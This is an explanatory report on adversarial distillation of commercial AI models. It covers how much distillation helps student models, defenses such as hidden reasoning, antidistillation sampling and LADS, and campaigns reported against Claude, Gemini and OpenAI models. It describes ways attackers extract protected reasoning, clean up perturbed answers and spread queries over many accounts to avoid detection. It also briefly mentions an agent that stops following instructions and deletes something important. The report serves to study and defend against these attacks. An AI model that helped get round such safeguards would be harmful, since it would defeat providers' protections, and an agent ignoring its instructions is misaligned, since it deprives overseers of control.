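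DeepSeek owned the teacher, so it faced no query limit. An outsider would need at least 800,000 queries to collect a data set of this size, and more if they threw away bad answers. But s1 suggests that they could get much of the benefit in mathematics with a tiny fraction of that. This is probably because s1's student had already learned the mathematics in pretraining and mainly needed to learn to work through problems at length. A thousand examples couldn't supply knowledge that the student lacked.

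Later experiments also show that the gain depends heavily on the student's starting score. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained the open model Llama 3.2 3B on reasoning from three commercial models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 0.8% to 52–55%, compared with 3.4% after training on questions and final answers alone. The near-zero starting score suggests that the model often failed to answer in the expected form before this training, so some of the gain may not be new mathematical ability. On the harder MATH problems, training on final answers alone gave 11.3%, and adding the reasoning raised this only to 12.1–16.3%.

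In *DistillGuard* (2026), a student model that was already capable gained almost nothing from distillation. Qwen2.5 7B scored 68.4% on 500 MATH problems before training on answers from Qwen3 14B, and 67.8% afterwards. Its score on a programming test fell from 94.5% to 91.5%, while its conversation score rose slightly. Both models come from the same developer and share some of their training, so training on answers from another company's model might have helped more.

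More data can also make a small student worse, so a company with millions of stolen answers still has to find out which of them help. *AgentArk* (2026) distilled the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 into the 0.6-billion-parameter version. Moderate amounts of data sometimes helped, but with larger amounts the student's performance often stalled or declined. Lambert reports in Interconnects that researchers have seen many cases where a particular teacher's answers unexpectedly made the student worse. He attributes this to new examples interacting with the rest of the training data in ways that are hard to predict.

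### What the scaling laws leave out

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how good a model will be from its size, data and other inputs. In 2025, Busbridge and colleagues published one for distillation, which *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. It predicts how well the student will predict text from the student's number of parameters, the number of tokens in the distillation data, and the teacher's error. For a fixed student and amount of data, a better teacher helps up to a point, beyond which a still better teacher makes the student worse. Which teacher is best changes as the amount of training data increases.

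This law covers distillation during pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of text. It doesn't predict how much an already trained model would gain from another hundred thousand answers bought through an API. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studied a method in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher corrects them. The student's lowest error was nearly proportional to the teacher's, but there was a limit to how much a larger teacher could help. When two teachers had the same score, the smaller one produced the better student. These results relate the student's performance to the teacher's size or score, not to the number of queries.

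A company distilling a rival's model also gets less information per answer than many laboratory methods rely on. In the original form of distillation, the student model learns the probabilities the teacher model gives to every possible next token. Lambert points out that commercial APIs don't reveal enough for this, so outsiders have to train on the finished text. Any law fitted to full probabilities may therefore underestimate how many queries outsiders need.

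### Choosing prompts that teach more

Attackers can make up for some of this by choosing their questions well. Sun and colleagues' program starts with a large pool of possible questions and candidate answers, and gives each item the score

Γ = λ₁D + λ₂U + λ₃B.

D measures how different the item is from those the program has already sent to the teacher. U is the student's uncertainty about the right grade. B measures bias, or how much the student's grades change when the program adds irrelevant text or swaps the order of two answers. The λs set the weight of each part. The program discards the most isolated tenth of the pool as unrepresentative, sends the highest-scoring items to the teacher, trains the student on the results, and scores the pool again.

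The program also gets several training examples from each grade. If the teacher has separately scored ten answers to one question, the program can derive 45 comparisons between pairs of answers without another query. These comparisons agreed with the teacher's direct verdicts about 89% of the time. In one test against an OpenAI model, 59% of the student's scores were within one point of the teacher's on a ten-point scale, compared with 49% for the best earlier method.

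The attacker does all the selecting on their own machines, where a provider can't limit it, but they need a good pool to select from. This is the data budget D that Libon and colleagues distinguish from the query budget Q, and a large Q can be wasted if D is small. *SIEVE* (2026), a method for training models on knowledge expressed in natural language, compared 4,096 different prompts answered once each with 512 prompts answered eight times each. The student learned more from the 4,096 prompts, even though the total number of answers was the same. Repeated answers became more useful once the prompts covered the subject well.

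A cap on Q therefore most hinders distillers who choose their prompts carelessly. Someone who can identify the thousand most useful questions in a pool of 59,000 needs less than 2% of the queries that the whole pool would take. But if they can't judge the questions without seeing the teacher's answers, they may have to query the teacher on the wider pool first.

### Using the teacher as a grader

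Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against written criteria. A reward model scores the student model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

The number of grades the company needs from the teacher grows as the student practices. If the company has 10,000 tasks and the student attempts each one 16 times, one pass through the tasks takes 160,000 grades and ten passes take 1.6 million. Each pass needs new grades because the stored ones apply to attempts by an earlier version of the student. By contrast, the company can train several students on the same collection of written answers without querying the teacher again. Grades are much shorter than reasoning traces, so the provider may see a very large number of queries with short answers, though the queries can be long because they contain the work to be graded.

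Reinforcement learning can also need far fewer queries. Anthropic says some distillers use Claude to write the tasks, and that training takes tens of thousands of them. If a program can check the results, for example by running the student's code, the company doesn't need Claude to grade them. Alternatively, it could use about 2,000 queries to copy the grader, as Sun and colleagues did, and then grade millions of attempts on its own machines. The copy would make mistakes that the student could learn to exploit, so the student might end up worse.

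Distillation is also most vulnerable to interruption when the student depends on the provider's model as a grader during training. If the provider bans the accounts halfway through, the training has to stop or continue with a different grader. Lambert thinks it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek was running Claude in a live training loop, because DeepSeek had spread its access over so many accounts.

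### How much distillation contributes to rival models

Anthropic claims that the rapid advances of Chinese companies "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". It published the number of exchanges and what they targeted, but did not publish a measurement of how much any model improved. The Brookings Institution, as cited by Just Security, is more cautious, saying that distillation may partly explain how Chinese companies approach American performance with far less computing power.

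The best guess in Epoch AI's essay is that distillation can let a company reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, which would narrow a tenfold compute disadvantage but not remove it. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation. It did better than the best open models of its size while using a sixth of the training tokens, although other improvements may explain some of that. Epoch AI also considers it plausible that OpenAI's "mini" models have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini in only about 56% of comparisons. Mini models do considerably worse on some other tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

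The amounts of data also look large enough to matter. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, or 25 times the R1 training set, if each of its exchanges with Claude contained 10,000 tokens. Lambert estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. He compares this with the 20 billion that Olmo 3 used for supervised fine-tuning, the stage where a model learns from example answers, and thinks a tenfold increase in that data would be very reasonable. But he considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges barely enough for a serious experiment.

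That judgement is compatible with s1's use of only 1,000 examples. s1 aimed to improve one kind of reasoning in a model that had not been trained for it. DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model and its own training methods, so it had less to learn from each additional answer.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that the effect of distillation is overstated. According to the post, other models' answers mostly give a student a "cold start", enough initial skill to succeed at some tasks. The large gains come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts. A company without access to American models could instead get its cold start by paying Chinese experts to write out solutions, or by letting its model make many attempts and training it on the correct ones. DeepSeek's original R1 paper even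 described a version trained by reinforcement learning alone, which was less efficient but worked.

This is a good argument that Chinese progress would continue without distillation, but a weaker one that distillation helps little, because the post itself explains that companies prefer it to human experts for being vastly cheaper with much of the same quality. The cold start may also matter more for some skills than others. A student model that solves one mathematics problem in twenty can improve from there by practising, but one that never completes a long programming task has no successes to learn from, so examples from a stronger model should save the most effort on such tasks. Agentic coding was one of the main things that Moonshot and MiniMax sought from Claude.

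Evidence from finished models hasn't settled the matter. *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models*, a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle in October 2026, describes a report that Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash had benefited from distilling Astra. Even if both did, we wouldn't know by how much. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. We would expect a short gap from either extensive copying or good independent research. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a critical report from an American think tank, accepts that benchmark scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

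Comparing a suspected student's performance with its teacher's doesn't help much either. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models from unauthorised distillation don't reproduce the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, and gave the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1 as an example. Students can overtake their teachers when their developers add good training of their own. According to Lambert, Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was once ahead of Opus largely because the company had distilled Opus into it so well.

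Epoch AI compared companies' research spending to look for another sign of copying. A company that learns from the leaders should need fewer experiments, so it should use a larger share of its computing for final training runs. Of the two Chinese companies in the comparison, MiniMax used a larger share than OpenAI, as predicted, but Z.ai did not. With only three companies compared, Epoch AI calls the result inconclusive.

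Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* recommends sanctions in response to distillation but describes the amount of ability transferred as unclear and disputed. The evidence best supports the view that distillation makes catching up cheaper, perhaps several times cheaper for particular skills, but that companies still need their own reinforcement learning and research to build a leading model.

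### Where a student stops gaining

CNAS proposes training the same model with and without distilled data, which would measure the total benefit of distillation. To choose a query limit, a provider would also need to know how that benefit grows with the number of answers. An experiment could train copies of one student model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million answers, with each set containing the smaller ones, and then test each copy on many skills.

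The result would depend on how the prompts are chosen and how capable the student is, so the researchers would have to test both random and carefully selected prompts, and both a weak student and one close to the teacher's level. Each student should also go through the same reinforcement learning afterwards, since that training might erase an early advantage. Another group of students should learn from an open model that anyone can download. Only the difference between the two groups would show what the attacker gained from querying the closed model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could run this experiment with their own models as teachers.

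An attacker who gets 1,000 queries from each account needs ten accounts if the student stops improving at 10,000 answers, but 10,000 accounts if it keeps improving up to 10 million. The published experiments in which gains levelled off by about 1,000 examples involved a narrow task or a single kind of reasoning. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges suggest that it expected to keep benefiting well beyond that point, but that count doesn't show how large its training set was. Lambert says that most distillation uses a model to process and refine existing data, which can take many queries to produce a few good examples.

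## Defenses that make each answer less useful for copying

When a provider can't stop a distiller from collecting answers, it can try to make each answer less useful as training data. Suppose a student model needs 10,000 ordinary answers to learn a skill. If a defense halves what the student learns from each one, the distiller needs 20,000 answers and twice as many accounts. A defense could also limit how good the copy gets. If every answer leaves out something the student needs and can't learn elsewhere, extra queries won't supply it.

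The simplest defenses withhold information that the model produces, such as its token probabilities or reasoning trace, and leading providers already use them. Output perturbation instead changes the text that customers receive, and most of the public evidence on this method comes from small laboratory tests.

### Withholding probabilities and reasoning

A teacher model's probabilities for all possible next tokens carry more information than the chosen token alone. For example, after "The capital of Australia is", the text may show only "Canberra", while the probabilities also show that "Sydney" came second.

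A distiller who sees only text can estimate a probability by asking the same question repeatedly, but this uses up queries. Measuring a probability of 30% with a standard error of one percentage point takes 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.01², or 2,100 queries. An API that returned probabilities would give the exact figure from one query. According to Libon and colleagues, token probabilities were once widely available, but many providers have restricted them because of extraction risks such as the recovery of a model's last layer. The restrictions also deprive honest developers of information that can help them judge how reliable an answer is.

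Reasoning traces are now a more important target than final answers. The Frontier Model Forum lists their extraction among the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation. The final answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, but the trace gives a student model every step that led to it. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore show customers a summary written by another model instead of the trace itself.

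Anthropic compared the effects of full reasoning traces and summaries by training student models on reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8. Students trained on full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems, and those trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. How much of the benefit the summaries removed depends on the student's score before distillation. If it started at 60%, the summaries would have removed about two fifths of the benefit and left the distiller with a gain of nearly 12 points.

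OpenAI got a similar result with students that it trained on coding and defensive security tasks. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that students given exact traces did better than students given summaries, even after some reinforcement learning. This matters because a company copying a model would normally do its own reinforcement learning afterwards, which might have erased the early advantage.

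O'Shei nevertheless objects to hiding the traces, because customers pay for the reasoning tokens and because the trace often contains the first sign that an AI agent has stopped following its instructions. Someone who reads the full trace may be able to stop the agent before it deletes something important, but a summary may leave out that sign.

Providers can also add false information. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, showing that the API silently added definitions of invented tools to some sessions. A student model trained on those sessions might learn to use tools that don't exist. The code also contained a feature for summarising the model's reasoning between its uses of real tools.

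### How antidistillation sampling changes an answer

Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, leaves the trace visible but changes its wording. The provider uses a proxy student, a small model that stands in for whatever model the distiller is training. With it, the provider estimates how much each possible next token would harm a student that learned from it. The method has four steps:

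1. The provider calculates g, the gradient of the proxy's loss on a task such as school mathematics. The loss measures how badly the proxy does, and g is the direction in which a small change to its parameters φ would raise the loss fastest. The provider does this only once.
2. It makes two slightly altered copies of the proxy: a worse one with parameters φ + εg and a better one with parameters φ − εg, where ε is a small number.
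3. Each time the teacher is about to produce a token, both copies calculate probabilities for the next token too. Every candidate token y gets the score Δ(y) = [log p₊(y) − log p₋(y)] / 2ε, where p₊ is the probability from the worse copy and p₋ the probability from the better one.
4. The provider draws the next token with a probability proportional to p(y)^(1/τ) × e^(λΔ(y)), where p is the teacher's own probability, τ is the temperature and λ is the strength of the defense.

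A token has a high score if the worse copy is more likely to produce it than the better copy. The score also estimates the harm from training on that token. Training shifts a student's parameters in the direction that makes the token more likely, and Δ measures how closely that direction aligns with g, the direction that raises the loss. The provider hopes that tokens that would harm the proxy will also harm the distiller's student, although the two may be different models.

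When λ is zero, the teacher's answers are unchanged. To see the effect of a larger λ, suppose that τ is 1 and the teacher gives one token a probability of 60% and another 40%. If λΔ is 0 for the first token and 1 for the second, the second token's weight rises from 0.4 to 0.4 × e, or about 1.09. Dividing by the new total gives it a probability of 64%, making it the likelier choice. If the teacher had given the second token only 1%, the same adjustment would have raised that to 2.7%. The defense therefore changes an answer mostly where the teacher has several plausible ways to continue, and Libon and colleagues confirmed this in their measurements.

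In the original tests, settings that lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 20 percentage points lowered the student's by about 40%. Some students ended up worse than before they trained on the teacher's answers. Raising the teacher's temperature until it made as many mistakes hardly affected the students, so the scores had an effect that random noise did not.

The defense still has serious drawbacks for a provider. A teacher whose accuracy falls from 90% to 70% makes three times as many mistakes, and every customer gets them. The defense also needs two extra calculations with the proxy for every token. This nearly doubles the computation in these tests, where the teacher has 7 billion parameters and the proxy has 3 billion, though the increase would be small for a teacher with hundreds of billions.

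### What an attacker can recover

In the original tests, the attacker asked each question once and trained the student on whatever answer came back. In June 2026, Libon and colleagues repeated the tests with an attacker who makes more effort. They used the same models. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, the proxy was Qwen2.5 3B, and the student was Llama 3.2 3B. The attacker had D = 5,231 distinct questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The main tests used five strengths of the defense, from λ = 0.0553 to λ = 0.107, all of which left the teacher with at least 70% accuracy.

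The researchers first cleaned up the answers, which takes no extra queries. Antidistillation sampling tends to insert irrelevant words at the start of paragraphs and produce long runs of nonsense. One answer correctly worked out how many minutes a man spends on his dog each day, then continued with line after line of "xD". Once such a repetition starts, the teacher becomes increasingly likely to continue it, sometimes until the answer reaches its maximum length. The researchers deleted the repetitions with a simple program that needed no knowledge of the defense. This alone raised the student's accuracy above its starting point at all five strengths of the defense.

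Using GPT-4o mini to delete other stray tokens weakened the defense further. The student then lost only about as much accuracy as the teacher did, so the defense harmed honest customers roughly as much as it harmed the distiller. Discarding answers with wrong results helped the distiller only slightly, and filtering out improbable tokens made the student worse than deleting repetitions alone did.

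The attacker can also ask again when an answer is wrong. With a query budget of Q = D, retrying made almost no difference, because each retry took the place of a new question. With budgets of 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 times D, the attacker retried each wrong answer up to twice before starting again on the whole set, and student accuracy rose steadily with the budget.

| What the attacker does | Total queries | Result for the student |
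|---|---|---|
| Trains on the answers as they arrive | 5,231 | About 40% less accurate at the strongest of the five settings |
| Deletes repetitions first | 5,231 | Better than before distillation at all five settings |
| Deletes repetitions and retries wrong answers | 10,462 or more | Almost as good as without the defense at the three weakest settings |

At those weaker settings, about 5,000 extra short queries nearly cancelled the defense's effect. A query cap would have to be very low to prevent this.

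An API can also help the attacker by letting customers write the beginning of the model's answer. This leaves the model less uncertain about how to continue, so the defense has fewer opportunities to change the text. With this feature, the student gained about five more percentage points, and with the larger budgets it almost fully recovered at all five strengths. DeepSeek offers the feature, while Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

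These results may not apply to every kind of distillation. The attacker in the experiment knew the correct answer to each problem, so it could tell which ones to retry. A distiller can check code by running it, but would find it harder to check legal advice or an essay. The experiment also covered only one defense, one set of problems and small models, and it didn't combine antidistillation sampling with summarised traces.

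Some evidence suggests that other defenses have the same weakness. *The Distillation Game*, by Allouah and colleagues, treats distillation as a contest between a teacher that tries to limit copying and a student that adapts. The adaptive student gives more weight to the traces it is likely to learn most from. Antidistillation defenses were significantly less effective against it than against a student that weighted every trace equally. Like deleting repetitions, this reweighting happens entirely on the attacker's machines, so a query limit can't prevent it.

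### Why honest users' retries matter

Antidistillation sampling gives honest customers more wrong answers, and they will ask again when they notice one. A provider that uses the defense must leave room for these retries in its query limits. Libon and colleagues argue that researchers should let the attacker retry as often as an honest customer would need to. They call the resulting allowance the matched-utility budget:

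Q = D × the average number of queries it takes to get a correct answer.

If every question had a 70% chance of a correct answer, the average would be 1/0.7, or about 1.43 queries, and the attacker in the experiment would get about 7,470. Differences in difficulty between questions raise the average. If half the questions had a 95% chance and the other half 45%, the teacher's overall accuracy would still be 70%, but the average would be about 1.64 queries.

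A stronger defense produces more wrong answers, which increases the matched-utility budget. At the higher strengths in the tested range, this budget was enough for the student to recover almost completely. The true budget would be larger, because the researchers averaged only over questions that the teacher answered correctly within 16 attempts. At λ = 0.182, which is outside the useful range, the teacher did so for only 67% of the questions, and the average over those questions still implied a budget of more than four times D.

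A provider can't make this defense work by restricting retries, because honest customers would also be left with wrong answers. But the calculation assumes only that customers and distillers make the same number of attempts per question, not that they ask the same number of questions. A student might retry ten homework problems a night, while a distiller has thousands of problems to get through. A limit on total queries could still force the distiller to open more accounts, unless the limit has to be high enough for businesses that also process thousands of documents.

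The calculation also applies only when a defense makes the answers themselves worse. If a provider hides the reasoning but gives the same final answer, honest customers have no extra reason to retry.

### Making extra accounts less useful

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defense that leaves answer quality unchanged. It targets a distiller who spreads queries over many accounts so that each account looks like an ordinary customer. According to the paper, existing defenses make answers worse for everyone, rely on detecting suspicious accounts, or add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. A watermark may later help a provider prove that a student model trained on its text, but it doesn't stop the copying.

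The LADS method controls the randomness in a model's answers. A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so it can answer the same question in different ways. A computer generates these random choices from a starting number called a seed, and the same question with the same seed produces the same answer. LADS chooses the seed based on the general meaning of the question and how many questions of that kind the account has already asked.

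When a customer asks the same question three times from one account, the count changes each time. The seeds therefore differ, and the customer gets three independent answers, as they would without the defense. When a distiller asks the question once from each of three accounts, the count is the same on all three, so the distiller gets the same answer three times. If the accounts ask similar but not identical questions, the answers differ but share the same randomness, which makes them less varied than independent answers.

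Diao and colleagues analyse the effect on the student mathematically, starting with a simplified model that takes no prompts. A distiller has K accounts and makes T queries from each. The generalisation gap is the difference between the student's average loss on its training data and its average loss on new data. For n independent training examples, the gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

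2R(n) + B × √(log(1/δ) / 2n).

B is the largest possible loss on one example. R(n) measures the student's flexibility, meaning how well it could fit pure noise, and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Both terms therefore get smaller as the student trains on more independent examples.

With ordinary sampling, K accounts making T queries each provide n = K × T independent answers. In the simplified version of LADS, every account gets the same first answer, the same second answer, and so on. The distiller then has only T different answers, so n = T, and the bound on the gap is larger by a factor of √K. For example, 100 accounts with 1,000 queries each would normally provide 100,000 independent answers. Under the simplified version of LADS, they provide only 1,000, and the bound is ten times as large.

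LADS would therefore work well with a cap on each account's queries. In the simplified case, extra accounts add nothing, so the distiller has to send more queries from each account, which takes longer or makes the account more conspicuous.

The benefit is smaller when the distiller asks real questions. Two accounts asking about different subjects get different seeds, and even with the same seed, different questions produce different answers. The mathematical result for this case depends on how varied the task's questions are. Diao and colleagues designed LADS mainly for distillers who copy one skill, such as mathematics or programming, and it should do less against one who collects answers on many unrelated subjects.

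The tests of LADS on mathematics and programming used a large Qwen3.5 model as the teacher and three students of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The image-generation tests spread the requests over 50 simulated accounts. In both areas, the students did worse when they learned from answers that LADS had produced.

LADS is "lossless" for any single account, but honest customers as a group lose some variety. If thirty pupils each asked a model for the same essay in the same words, and none had asked for anything similar before, LADS would give them all the same essay. The researchers suggest mixing shared and independent randomness to restore some variety, but this would also give a distiller more varied training data.

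### OpenAI's and Anthropic's results with hidden reasoning

Hiding a reasoning trace works only if attackers can't get the model to reveal it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes a large-scale campaign to extract hidden traces, which OpenAI calls "protected reasoning". The operators carried encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another and got the model to reproduce it in readable form, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database.

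OpenAI noticed a little of this activity on July 1. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI counted 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and that there were 15,000 suspicious users by July 28, when it stopped the campaign. The July 24 and 25 figures average four matching prompts per user over two days, too few for any practical cap on individual accounts to have interfered.

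OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, but it doesn't know whether all the activity was related. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, and the company has since fixed it. OpenAI also banned accounts and tightened its controls on new ones.

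In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described further protections. The API now drops protected reasoning if a customer edits an earlier part of the conversation, and a separate classifier checks whether the model is leaking its reasoning through the instructions it sends to software tools. O’Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra.

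If real attacks succeeded at the same rates, collecting 100,000 traces would have taken about 185,000 attempts on the older model and would take 50 million on the newer one. This adds far more to the attacker's work than any of the perturbation experiments did, without changing the final answers. But the figures come from a fixed set of tests. The July campaign used a method that OpenAI called novel, and one new method that works reliably could bring the number of attempts back down until the company notices it.

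On October 12, Anthropic announced "early evidence" that new methods have reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%, measured in reasoning tokens (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). The company said the number of tokens distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower" than before, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle (*Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

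许 describes three parts to the defense:

- **Access to reasoning.** API accounts created after August 31, 2026 can't edit the history of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Older models can't read newer models' reasoning, and only the organisation that made a request can use the resulting reasoning from Sonnet 5.5.
- **Classifiers.** A two-stage system looks for attempts to extract reasoning and blocks them. Anthropic puts its false-positive rate, the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly blocks, below 0.1%.
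- **Repeated attempts.** Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits, and Anthropic charges for the blocked requests.

Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after they began an attack.

The 90 to 99% reduction is in extracted reasoning and doesn't measure how much worse the distillers' models became. Distillers can still collect final answers and summaries, and the summaries were enough for a student to reach 71.8% in Anthropic's own test. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so the true reduction is smaller if some distillers have switched to methods it doesn't recognise.

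The remaining traces could still be useful. If distillers had been extracting a million traces a month, a 99% reduction would leave them with 10,000, and a 90% reduction with 100,000. The s1 project needed only 1,000 to improve a model's mathematical reasoning. But losing 90% of its data might seriously set back a company that wants to copy a wide range of programming skills.

A false-positive rate of 0.1% is low for one customer, but across a large service the classifiers could block up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. If the service received only 100 attacks alongside those million requests, most of the blocked requests would be legitimate.

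Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers sometimes block legitimate requests and that its new rules on conversation history require some developers to update their software. The rules exempt API accounts created before September, which may make older accounts more attractive to distillers. The company has given up what it calls meaningful revenue by turning away distillers' traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens. It warns that other providers have a financial reason to keep serving these customers, and that distillers will move to less protected models unless the rest of the industry adopts similar defenses. OpenAI has found that other companies' models share the weakness exploited in the July campaign, and has given the details to the Frontier Model Forum.

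## Recognising one attacker behind many accounts

A query limit on each account slows a large attacker only if accounts are hard to replace or the provider can tell which ones belong together. The attackers that companies have described controlled thousands of accounts and often sent only modest traffic through each. To catch them, a provider needs account-level monitoring, which means judging each account or group of linked accounts by its whole pattern of queries.

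### The campaigns companies have reported

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning. Google thinks the operators wanted to reproduce that reasoning in languages other than English. Its systems recognised the attack as it happened, but the company didn't name the operators or say how many accounts they used.

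Anthropic's counts are much larger. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Anthropic sent a letter about Alibaba to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren on June 10, following its February announcement about three Chinese laboratories. Anthropic called the alleged Alibaba campaign the largest known attack of its kind on the company, according to Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave a far higher figure for Alibaba and added figures for Moonshot, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai.

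| Model | Operator, according to the provider | Period in 2026 | Queries | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Not named | Reported in February | Over 100,000 | Not published |
| Claude | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Reported in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Claude | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Claude | Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | About 25,000 |
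| Claude | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Claude | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| Claude | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Claude | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not published |

The two Alibaba periods overlap from May 1 to June 5, and Anthropic hasn't explained how the totals relate, so adding them could count many queries twice. If the earlier traffic was spread evenly and the later total includes the part from the overlapping dates, about 23 million queries appear in both. The other 128 million would then fall between June 6 and July 31, at an average of 2.3 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the earlier period. Under those assumptions, daily traffic would have more than tripled after Anthropic had identified the campaign.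 But Anthropic may also have got better at recognising Alibaba's accounts, which would raise the count even if the traffic had stayed the same.

All these figures and attributions come from the companies whose models the operators were allegedly copying, and outsiders can't check them against the logs. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) points out that Google's report is a self-assessment that presents the company as both victim and hero. Anthropic cites some outside support, saying that industry partners saw the same operators on their own platforms in some of the February cases. Chen and Li reported that China's Ministry of Commerce has called the US government's similar accusations groundless.

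The totals also include queries with different purposes. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded some customer requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model. Moonshot saved at least part of this traffic for training, but not all of the 23 million queries necessarily became training examples.

### How little traffic each account sends

The Alibaba campaign from April to June averaged about 1,150 queries per account. Over 45 days, that is 26 a day, which could easily be one person using a chat application at work. The same division gives very different results for other campaigns:

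| Campaign | Average queries per account per day |
|---|---|
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests over ten days | 6 |
| Xiaomi | 13 |
| Alibaba, April to June | 26 |
| Zhipu, reasoning extraction over ten days | 280 |
| Alibaba, at the later peak | 860 |

The Zhipu figure is accurate only if all 770,609 queries in its extraction system went through the 273 accounts that Anthropic counted. The averages also don't show how long each account lasted. If a typical Alibaba account lasted only five days in the spring, it sent 230 queries a day while it was active.

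Even 860 queries a day could come from an honest customer. A coding tool that sends a request every 20 seconds reaches that number in less than five hours. OpenAI's published limit for a customer who has bought $5 of credit would allow 860 queries in about ten seconds, so limits of that size wouldn't have interfered with any of these campaigns.

A much lower cap wouldn't have helped much either. With a daily cap of 20 queries per account, Alibaba's operators would have needed 32,000 accounts instead of 25,000 to send 640,000 queries a day, and many ordinary customers would have reached the cap by midday.

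If an account sends r queries a day and lasts T days before the provider bans it, its yield is m = r × T. At 26 queries a day, Anthropic would have had to ban each account within four days to bring m down to about 100. At the later peak of nearly 3 million queries a day, the operators could collect 800,000 answers, as many as DeepSeek used to distill R1, in less than seven hours. A provider therefore has very little time to act against a large group of accounts, even if each one looks unremarkable.

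### What links accounts

Anthropic attributed its February cases using network addresses, the servers that carried the traffic and request metadata. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek spread the work across its accounts to get more answers, get them reliably and avoid detection.

Metadata can also identify the people behind the accounts. Anthropic traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. A provider can stop a campaign by banning a group of linked accounts without knowing who controls them, but it needs to know who they are to accuse a company in public or to recognise the same operator later.

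Each kind of signal has a weakness:

| Signal | What links the accounts | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | One card or payment method pays for several accounts | Operators use virtual or stolen cards |
| Timing | Accounts start, stop or change models together | Resellers mix in other customers' traffic |
| Network | Requests come through the same addresses or servers | Proxies send them through ordinary home connections |
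| Prompts | Many accounts send similar instructions | Questions taken from real users vary naturally |

A provider can link accounts by combining weak signals. Two accounts that use the same internet address may belong to colleagues in one office. If they also share a payment card, switch models within the same hour and add the same unusual instruction to every question, coincidence is much less likely. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's software added a fixed instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning, so its accounts had that instruction in common even when their questions varied.

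Moonshot's February campaign was harder to recognise because it used several types of account and several routes to Claude. It sent 3.4 million queries through hundreds of accounts, or at least 3,400 per account, while the three February campaigns together averaged about 670 per account. The variety between accounts may have let Moonshot send more queries through each one before Anthropic noticed, but Anthropic hasn't published how long the accounts lasted.

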